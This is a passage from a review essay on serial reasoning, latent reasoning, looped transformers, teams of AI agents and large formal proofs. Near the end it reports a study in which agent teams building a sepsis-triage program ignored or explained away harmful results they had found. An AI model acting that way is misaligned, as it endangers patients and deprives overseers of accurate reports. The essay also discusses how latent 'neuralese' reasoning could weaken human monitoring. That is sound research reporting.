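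The most informative experiment varied the number of slots in a network that predicts how balls bounce. All the slots share the same weights, so adding slots widens the channel without making the network much larger. The separation score measures how cleanly the network assigns each ball to its own module, with 1 being perfect.

| Slots | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace, pairwise communication | 0.28 | 0.083 |
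| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the decline at ten slots as support for a limited channel. The decline is some of the best evidence that a channel can be too wide, but the same table shows that it can also be too narrow, since two slots did worse than no workspace. The best number of slots may depend on the number of balls. The sudden fall between eight and ten slots could also come from unstable training, and the result comes from only one task.

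If the workspace forces a network to form abstractions, it should help most with unfamiliar material. The researchers tested this by training networks on one Atari video game and then on another. The workspace raised the median score by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second, a useful gain but no larger on the new game. Networks also learned more slowly when the researchers reset the slots at every layer, so some of the benefit comes from memory.

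### Chaining additions

A workspace could also help a network apply a familiar operation many times in a row. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) tests this with single-digit addition, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The network has an input module, a module that adds one and an output module. All three exchange information through a workspace of ten numbers. At each step, a small network called the router sets how much each module contributes to the workspace.

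To add 3 to 2, the router should open the input module to load the 2, open the adding module three times to reach 5, then open the output module. The router learns this sequence only from being scored on the answer at each of 20 time steps. It got every sum right when the training data covered all the numbers to be added.

The researchers then left some of these numbers out of training. For example, they trained the router to add numbers from 1 to 7 and tested whether it could add 9. They compared it with a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory vector as it reads a sequence. The workspace network did significantly better in every test except one, in which the networks trained on 1 to 7 had to add 8.

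The networks' internal states suggest why. The workspace network took longer to reach an answer when it had more to add, as it would if it were counting. The states of the LSTM and the transformer hardly changed over the 20 steps, which suggests that they gave a memorised answer right away.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers had built the adding module by hand. The router only had to learn how many times to use it, while the other two networks had to learn how to add one. In another version, the network learned the adding module and read handwritten digits. It got 90% of sums right, but the researchers didn't include it in the comparison. They also never varied the width of the workspace. The experiment therefore shows the value of having a reusable operation and a place to store its result, both of which a model can also get by writing out its steps.

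### Letting only relations through

The relational bottleneck of Webb and colleagues restricts what kind of information gets through. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) reported the original experiments and introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network. One part of this network turns each image into a vector, and another part, the controller, makes the decisions without receiving those vectors. The two parts interact only through a memory, which stores each image vector beside a label that the controller writes.

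Suppose the network sees a dog, a cat and the same dog again. The controller writes a first label beside the dog. When the cat arrives, the memory compares it with the dog and outputs low confidence because the match is poor. When the dog returns, it matches the first entry, and the controller gets the first label back with high confidence. The controller can now learn that the third item matches the first, which is the ABA rule.

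The network scored at least 95% on unfamiliar images in all four tasks. In the simplest task, deciding whether two images are the same, it trained on only two images and was tested on the other 98. In the most extreme tests, it trained on only a few hundred problems.

The same idea works in a transformer. Webb and colleagues describe a design called the Abstractor, which compares objects as ordinary attention does but then passes on learned placeholders instead of information about the objects themselves. It learned to sort objects much faster than a standard transformer did.

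The review also describes networks learning to count out a requested number of objects. Children learn the first few numbers slowly and then, at around five, pick up the rest quickly. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network did the same. The transformer took about as long to learn each number as the one before, and an LSTM took longer with each new number. The networks without the restriction eventually learned to count, but learning earlier numbers helped them less with later ones.

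The gains have a drawback, because a controller that never receives the image vectors can't tell a dog from a plane. Webb and colleagues accept that human reasoning mixes abstract patterns with concrete knowledge, and they suggest a bottleneck that lets some of the detail through.

### When training data are plentiful

More data reduces the advantage of the relational bottleneck. A competing model, the Relation Net, also compares objects in pairs but can learn any kind of comparison, including ones that depend on irrelevant visual details. With 10,000 training problems, it did badly on rules involving three objects, even when all the objects had appeared in training. With 100,000, it could apply such a rule to new objects, but it still failed when training included very few objects.

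That remaining failure matters less for large language models, whose training text mentions a very wide variety of things. They learn many abstract patterns without a built-in restriction.

A narrow channel could still help a large model learn more from the same text, but these experiments are too small to show whether it does. The workspace transformers had four to six layers, and the data were mostly simple images and puzzles. Nobody in this line of work has trained a large language model with and without a narrow channel using the same data and amount of computation.

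### Coconut: feeding vectors back

Latent reasoning widens the channel by replacing written steps with internal vectors. Normally, a model that has worked out that Ann's mother is Beth writes "Beth" and reads the word back at its first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that skips the word and uses the last layer's output vector as the next input to the first layer. Each pass is still a serial step, but far more information can move from one pass to the next. In GPT-2, the small 2019 model used in the paper, a token carries at most 16 bits, while the vector has at least 768 numbers. In principle, the vector could represent "probably Beth, possibly Carol" without choosing between them.

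A model has to learn to use these vectors. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write out its reasoning in full. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They trained the model to predict only the text that followed the vectors, so the vectors could hold anything that helped with that prediction. Without this gradual schedule, the model scored 14.4% on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which was lower than the score of a model trained to answer without any reasoning.

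The table gives accuracy on GSM8k and on ProsQA, a logic test the researchers designed. In ProsQA, the model reads statements of the form "every A is a B" about made-up categories and follows a chain of them to decide which of two categories something belongs to. Some chains lead to dead ends.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
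| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, with nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the model searching several paths at once. In one example, the most likely first step had a probability of only 33%. After another vector, the model gave a probability of 87% to a category on a different branch, as if it had kept both branches open.

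The last two rows of the table cast doubt on this explanation. Models with no vectors to feed back did almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain came from the gradual training. Later tests found that removing the vectors from trained models also made little difference. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) removed them from Coconut models based on GPT-2 and on three newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and at most 1% of the ProsQA predictions changed. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a Coconut model scored 98.0% on a similar task with its vectors and 97.8% without them.

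The written reasoning in this comparison was also weak. The researchers trained the model that reasoned in writing to produce only a correct path, so it never learned to backtrack from a dead end. Mirtaheri and colleagues' small transformers had the same weakness until they learned to write out their wrong turns too.

On GSM8k, the vectors improved accuracy by 10 points over pause tokens. Coconut generated about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning. When Hao and colleagues trained models to skip written steps without replacing them with vectors, accuracy fell quickly. Coconut may therefore be the better choice when there is time for only a few passes.

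Giving Coconut models more passes did not close the accuracy gap. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained them with 6 to 21 vectors per problem. As the number of vectors rose, accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speed advantage over written reasoning shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. The extra serial steps passed information at full width, but the models didn't learn to do anything useful with them.

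*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a general trade-off in which written reasoning suits exact calculation because each token commits the model to one value, while latent reasoning suits exploration because a vector can keep several options open. The claim about written reasoning is plausible, but the claim about latent reasoning relies on Coconut's ProsQA score, most of which doesn't depend on the vectors.

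### Recurrent depth

A model can also reuse its own layers before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers *P*, a core *R* of four layers that runs repeatedly, and two closing layers *C*:

*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

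output = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

Here *x* is the text so far, and *s*₀ is random noise. The core receives the processed text *e* again on every loop, so it doesn't have to keep the question in its state. With 32 loops, the eight distinct layers run as a sequence of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The state has 5,280 numbers at each position, or about 84,000 bits at 16 bits per number. If the core works out "Beth" in one loop, it can look up her birthplace in the next with the same weights. Zhang and colleagues used the same principle to fix their small model's failures on two-hop questions.

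A pass with 32 loops runs more than 16 times as many layers in sequence as a pass with one, so each token takes correspondingly longer to generate. Fast hardware would make a model with that many loops more practical.

The table shows scores on GSM8k, with the models writing out their steps as well.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Same layers, core run once | 180 billion | 1.8% |
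| Huginn, 32 loops | 180 billion | 9.0% |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 800 billion | 34.8% |
| Huginn, cut to one loop after training | 800 billion | 0% |

The first two models were trained on the same amount of text, but the looped one used far more computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. OLMo-2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text, scored 62%.

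Loops helped some tasks much more than others. On a test of everyday common sense, the model needed only about eight loops to get near its best score, while its mathematics scores kept improving with more loops. The gap between the looped and unlooped models was smaller on simple recall of scientific facts. A model with few distinct layers has less room to store facts, but it can still use the ones it is given. When the researchers supplied a relevant fact with each question in another science test, Huginn's score rose from 38% to 49%, a bigger gain than most of the comparison models made.

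It is less clear that Huginn reasons step by step in its loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn's vectors during arithmetic and found little sign of an orderly sequence. When the researchers stopped Huginn from writing out its steps, extra loops did not make up for the lost accuracy on GSM8k. They note that better tools might still find hidden steps.

### Loops at equal compute

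Is looping worth the computation? Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models to find out. Every model ran 20 layers per token, but some used 20 distinct layers while others reused a smaller block two, four or eight times. The researchers then estimated how large an ordinary model would have to be to predict text equally well:

effective size = *N*(once) + *r*^φ · *N*(loop)

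*N*(once) is the number of parameters used once, *N*(loop) is the number in the repeated block and *r* is the number of loops. φ would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if repeating it achieved nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so running a block four times is as good as having about 1.9 distinct blocks. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

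The researchers also widened the channel between loops by using two parallel residual streams instead of one. This raised φ to 0.65, making four loops equivalent to about 2.5 blocks. Information seems to get lost between loops, and the extra width recovers some of it. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they didn't give the unlooped models a second stream.

These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and reasoning might benefit more. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models recalled fewer facts but matched or beat ordinary ones on reasoning tests. In their own experiments, scores on mathematical word problems showed no consistent difference, though the models may have been too small to show one. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore leave the question open.

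Looping looks better when memory is the limit. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same number of parameters and the same training text, but let the looped ones use more computation. At 1.3 billion parameters, looping added 3 points on a broad set of tests. But the gains soon level off. A 140-million-parameter version scored 7.5 on those tests with one loop, 13.5 with four and 14.0 with eight.

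Prairie and colleagues also fixed a common cause of training failure in looped models. If each loop makes part of the state 10% larger, 32 loops make it 21 times larger, and the numbers soon become unmanageably large. Their design ensures that the part of the old state carried directly into the next loop always shrinks.

A model may not need many loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) looped a programming model and got the best results with a single extra loop. Combining that loop with written reasoning improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. According to the paper, this is because writing divides a problem into steps, while the loop improves the model's work on each one.

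### Small recursive models and ARC

Much smaller recursive networks drew attention in 2025 for their results on ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, combines a slow module with a fast one and goes over its answer several times. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on the first version of ARC, higher than some language models thousands of times larger.

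The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured a score of 32% on puzzles it had kept hidden, then examined where the score came from. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points, so having two modules made little difference. Feeding the answer back for revision mattered much more, with the first round alone adding 13 points. The network had also trained on many rotated and recoloured versions of the example grids from the puzzles it would face. Most of its score came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from skills carried over from others.

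The Tiny Recursive Model then replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters, which scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. Researchers were still developing the approach in late 2026, for example in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026). These models are good evidence that a small network can solve difficult puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. But each is trained for one kind of puzzle, so they don't show that recursion produces a general ability to reason.

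### Latent reasoning against written reasoning

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that early latent methods fell further behind written reasoning on GSM8k as models grew, and suggests that training is part of the problem. A written chain gives the model a correct token to predict at every position. Latent steps usually have no such target, so they can drift away from useful computation.

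The paper's own method, LOTUS, uses a looped transformer. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it matched written reasoning on GSM8k and did better on average on tests unlike its training data. The thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than with short written equations and 6.9 times faster than with full sentences. This is the best case so far for a wide internal channel, but the main benefit is speed. GSM8k is also easy by current standards, and the model is far smaller than the leading ones.

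Written reasoning may have advantages besides extra depth. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) found it 10 points more accurate than latent reasoning, although the two scored almost the same on the paper's measure of reasoning depth. The paper suggests that writing keeps a model's computation focused on the problem. A simpler possibility is that the measure misses some useful work. Such comparisons are often hard to interpret because latent methods usually change the amount of computation as well as the medium, as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out.

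Text also had practical advantages. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a written chain at once, because the chain already exists. Coconut has to compute each vector before it can start on the next, which makes training slow. Its training also relied on written chains, which it was meant to replace. People can also read a written chain, but they can't read reasoning in vectors, which is informally called "neuralese". *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) calls this readability an accidental safety benefit, because it lets people and more trusted models check what a system is thinking.

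Models may be starting to do less of their reasoning in text. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this might be the biggest setback for AI safety so far if the story was accurate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth" and describes it as working outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. That description is misleading if the technique resembles Huginn's, because looping adds serial steps, though the model doesn't write them down.

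A model with recurrent depth can still write out its reasoning. Huginn did much better when it wrote out its steps, and LoopCoder-v2 gained most from using loops and text together. A large model could do more of its reasoning inside each pass and still use text to carry results from one pass to the next. It is unclear from the reports about Astra how much of its ability comes from looping. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare it with an unlooped model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

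## Teams of agents: communication between separate reasoners

Developers can put several models to work on the same problem instead of widening the channel inside one model. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each agent in a team is a complete reasoner with its own text and its own forward passes, and it usually gets information from the others only through written text, in messages and shared files.

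The serial step is also much longer. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second before it sends a message, the agent that needs the message waits 20 seconds, or 2,000 forward passes.

### More throughput, the same serial speed

Adding agents to a team raises its throughput but doesn't shorten a chain of dependent steps. Suppose a team has to write 60 reports, and each takes an agent ten minutes. If the reports are independent, one agent needs ten hours and 60 agents need ten minutes. If each report depends on the conclusion of the one before, 60 agents still need ten hours, because only one can work at a time.

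FormaTheoria, a system built by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, combines parallel and serial work to translate mathematical papers into code that a computer can check. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, one of its proofs involves 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements has 458. If every statement took the same time, many agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one agent, since 30,298 / 458 is about 66. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times faster. Part of the gap probably arises because the system, for safety, makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. As Amdahl's law predicts, this serial work limits the gain.

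Agents also spend time reading each other's messages. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, since each agent can pair with *n* − 1 others and each pair is counted once. Four agents have 6 possible links, eight have 28 and a thousand have 499,500.

Suppose a job contains 600 minutes of perfectly divisible work, and every agent must then spend two minutes reading an update from each of the others. The job takes

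*T*(*n*) = 600/*n* + 2(*n* − 1) minutes

| Agents | Work | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 128 |
| 17 | 35 | 32 | 67 |
| 50 | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| 100 | 6 | 198 | 204 |

The team is fastest with 17 agents. Routing all messages through one of the 17 cuts the number of links from 136 to 16 and greatly reduces the total reading. But it doesn't save any time in this example, because the coordinator still has to read 16 updates one after another. To save time, the team has to send fewer or shorter messages.

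*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured a similar curve in teams of agents that build web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination raised the number of tokens per agent, but those teams might still finish sooner or produce better software.

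### Tasks that split up and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the prompts, tools and maximum number of reasoning rounds the same, so team members had to share the rounds that a single agent could use alone.

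The study compared four team designs. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step combines their answers. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate over several rounds. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out tasks and checks the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but the workers send some messages directly to each other.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with a team, from worst design to best |
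|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a gain of 81% in financial analysis means that the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In those tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, which was to craft objects, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, though only the third was necessary.

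Financial analysis and Minecraft planning differed in how well the work split into independent parts. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast in their results, because they scored 0.407 and 0.419 on the researchers' complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to coordination, which uses up rounds that the agents need for reasoning. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the cause. Independent teams had the least overhead, at 58% above a single agent, but lost the most in Minecraft, while hybrid teams had the most overhead, at 515%, and lost the least. Although these overheads are averages across tasks, they suggest that communication reduced the losses. Splitting a sequential task among agents that have small budgets and see only part of the problem may do more harm than the messages. A team that gave every agent a full budget might lose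 less, but it would cost more to run.

The study also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark. The software results fit this pattern, but the command-line results show that a low starting score didn't guarantee a gain. Only one of the six benchmarks produced large improvements, and the average change across all six was −0.3%, so the 45% threshold depends heavily on a small set of tasks. If the threshold holds more widely, teams will become less useful for any given task as single models improve, and more of their value will come from tasks too big for one agent.

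In the study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not of the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

### Facts that no single agent has

A team may also fail because its members don't tell each other the right things. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are tasks where each person's facts favour the wrong choice but the group's combined facts favour the right one.

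Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Ann has six points in her favour and Bob has three. All three people know Bob's points, but each knows only two of Ann's, with no overlap. Everyone starts out preferring Bob by three points to two. If they pool what they know, Ann wins by six to three.

In the original experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. More than four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided the facts among the members to create a hidden profile.

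Probability explains part of this. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. The discussion therefore mostly repeats what everyone already knew. People may also hold back facts that count against the choice they prefer.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the test for language models. Each task has a control version in which a single agent receives all the facts and can find the right answer. If a team fails when the facts are divided among its members, their individual reasoning is not the cause.

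Teams of language models fail in much the same way as teams of people. *Consilience* (2026) summarises the results of HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado. Across 15 models from four families, agents kept settling on wrong answers even when the team collectively had all the facts it needed. Larger models and models with stronger general reasoning were not reliably better at pooling information.

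This is strong evidence that better parts don't automatically make a better system. But it isn't evidence that the channel was too narrow, because a missing fact typically fits into a sentence. The agents failed to send the fact or to give it enough weight, and running them faster wouldn't fix either failure. An agent can't easily tell which of its facts the others lack, just as Faye, in the proof about composing two functions, couldn't tell which birthplace Xavier needed.

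In a task this small, every agent could simply list all its facts. This stops working when each agent has read 100,000 tokens of documents and reports back in 500. Each agent then has to leave out 99.5% of the text and judge what matters before it knows what the others have found.

### Sharing internal states instead of text

Agents might communicate better if they exchanged vectors instead of text. A message of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,500 bits, while 500 residual-stream vectors of 4,096 numbers hold about 33 million bits. A vector could also represent more than one possible answer at once, as in Coconut.

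In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham and colleagues let agents debate in this way. At each position, an agent sent an average of all the token vectors, weighted by probability, instead of choosing one token. This improved accuracy over debate in text by a few points at most. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to translate the vectors one model has stored for its attention layers into a form another model can use. The second model scored a few points higher than when the two exchanged text, and the process took about half the time.

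These gains are small for a channel thousands of times wider. The tests mostly used questions that every agent could read in full, so the agents had little to tell each other. Hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent holds facts the others lack, would be a better test. If agents shared all their stored vectors, each could look up any fact that another had read, and none would have to decide in advance what to send. But the team would work much like one agent that has read everything, and it would have to search through far more material. People could also no longer read what the agents tell each other.

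### Two very large proofs

The largest successes of agent teams so far are in formalisation, the rewriting of a mathematical proof in a language, usually Lean, that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

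*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers solved this by moving the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the proof. The graph links each statement to the smaller statements an agent has split it into. Other agents can ask which statements are ready to work on, and each statement has its own file so that agents don't overwrite each other's work.

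Anthropic later repeated the proof with a much larger team, without Prove2Me and without a researcher to direct it. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
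| Direction | One researcher | A lead agent |

The second run was about nine times faster, but the speedup doesn't measure the benefit of adding agents because the run also used a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (minor theorems used to prove bigger ones) from the first run.

The second run is still a clear example of high throughput without high serial speed. The team wrote two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 19,000 tokens a second, but each agent averaged only 19. A single agent at that pace would need more than three years to write as much, and at 1,000 tokens a second it would need 23 days. A lone agent might need fewer tokens, since it would have nobody to coordinate with, but it could hardly have matched the team's time.

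The second, larger project concerns the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reports that its staff directed dozens of agents that formalised the whole proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

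Besides the translation, the agents and staff had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), one step in a 1986 proof of that theorem was false, and Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new theorem that fills the gap.

### What made the proofs divisible

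A mathematician can use a lemma knowing only its statement, which may take a few lines when the proof takes hundreds. Agents can therefore pass on just the statement, and one agent can build on a lemma while another is still proving it. The first Fermat proof relied on this heavily. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Lean's main mathematics library, and noted that the platform keeps statements separate from their proofs.

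Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same advantage more generally. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they have more trouble with long-lived colleagues who have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy.

The proof checker matters just as much, because it stops errors from building up. FormaTheoria's longest chain has 458 statements. If an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of a correct chain without a checker is about 1 in 10²¹. With a checker, the agent retries whenever a proof fails and needs about 509 attempts in total, so long tasks don't require an extremely low error rate at each step.

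A checker also lets one agent hand work to another safely. *FormaTheoria* (2026) explains that a major theorem can take tens of thousands of lines of Lean, typically more than an agent can write reliably in one run. Its system alternates between an agent that tries to prove a statement and another that breaks up any statement that is too hard. A permanent graph stores their progress, so the work can continue for far longer than any single agent could.

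The human classification had no such checker. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* describes the project as a collaboration in which trust and consensus were important. A mathematician who used another's result generally had to trust it or spend a long time checking it. With Lean, an agent can rely on a lemma from an unknown source. This saves much of the communication that a human group would need and gives AI teams an advantage unrelated to how fast their members think.

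Lean can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant. *Prove2Me* (2026) leaves that judgment to people, along with the choice of what to formalise and how to divide it into milestones. Axiom's agents also started from a plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents the initial blueprint, which has 108 milestones based on 139 papers and books.

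Both teams knew roughly what they had to do. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the first AI proof follows an exposition from 1995. People had therefore already done much of the work of finding the pieces and putting them in order.

When nobody knows how to solve a problem, a team of agents can check many intermediate results without getting closer to the answer. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After about 20 hours, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas, but Maier sees no sign in these numbers that a solution is closer. Twenty hours is too short to call the project a failure, and large teams may be able to solve open problems.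 According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one in 88 hours, and mathematicians outside the company were due to review the proof. Work is much easier to divide when the approach is known in advance, but knowing it may not always be necessary.

The shared databases in these projects resemble a global workspace, since any agent can read what another has posted. However, they can hold millions of entries, and each agent looks up only what it needs. Their success supports the argument that specialists need a common format, but not the argument that the shared store has to be small.

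### Checking less in a team

Unlike the lemmas of a proof, the parts of a program can all be correct and still combine into a harmful system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when nobody in a team is responsible for the whole. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked either alone or in a team with one manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part.

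The agents had two conflicting goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach the safety goal. Treating only those 27 would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

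Teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (the most capable model in the study), 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for two weaker models. But better models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

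The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

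Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The gap fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that this behaviour explains most of the gap, but it comes from observed behaviour, so something else about a run could affect both the testing and the result. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

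More communication did not reliably help. A group chat partly closed the sepsis gap for two of the stronger models, but several kinds of review, including reviews focused on safety, did not. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams handled the sepsis task about as safely as single agents.

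## Benchmarks: whether the gains are broad

AI systems scored far higher on most benchmarks in late 2026 than two years earlier, and the leading ones also wrote much more reasoning before they answered. The newer models also had better training, so the higher scores don't prove that longer reasoning caused the gains. To isolate the effect of serial thinking, researchers have to run one finished model on the same questions with the same tools and change only how long it thinks. Such comparisons are rare for the strongest models. Most headline scores compare different models, so they can show how broad the gains are but not what caused them.

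### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems written for the test, with answers a computer can check. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September.

Models also began to solve problems that nobody had solved before. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann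 hypothesis. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) lists the proof among the year's main results.

Written reasoning was almost certainly necessary for these proofs. Ward and colleagues found that without it, GPT-5.5 could only do tasks that take a person about three minutes. But it can't have been sufficient, since models had been writing long chains of thought for two years without producing results like these. The use of a single prompt means that no person helped along the way, but we can't infer from it how many tokens the model wrote or how many separate attempts it made.

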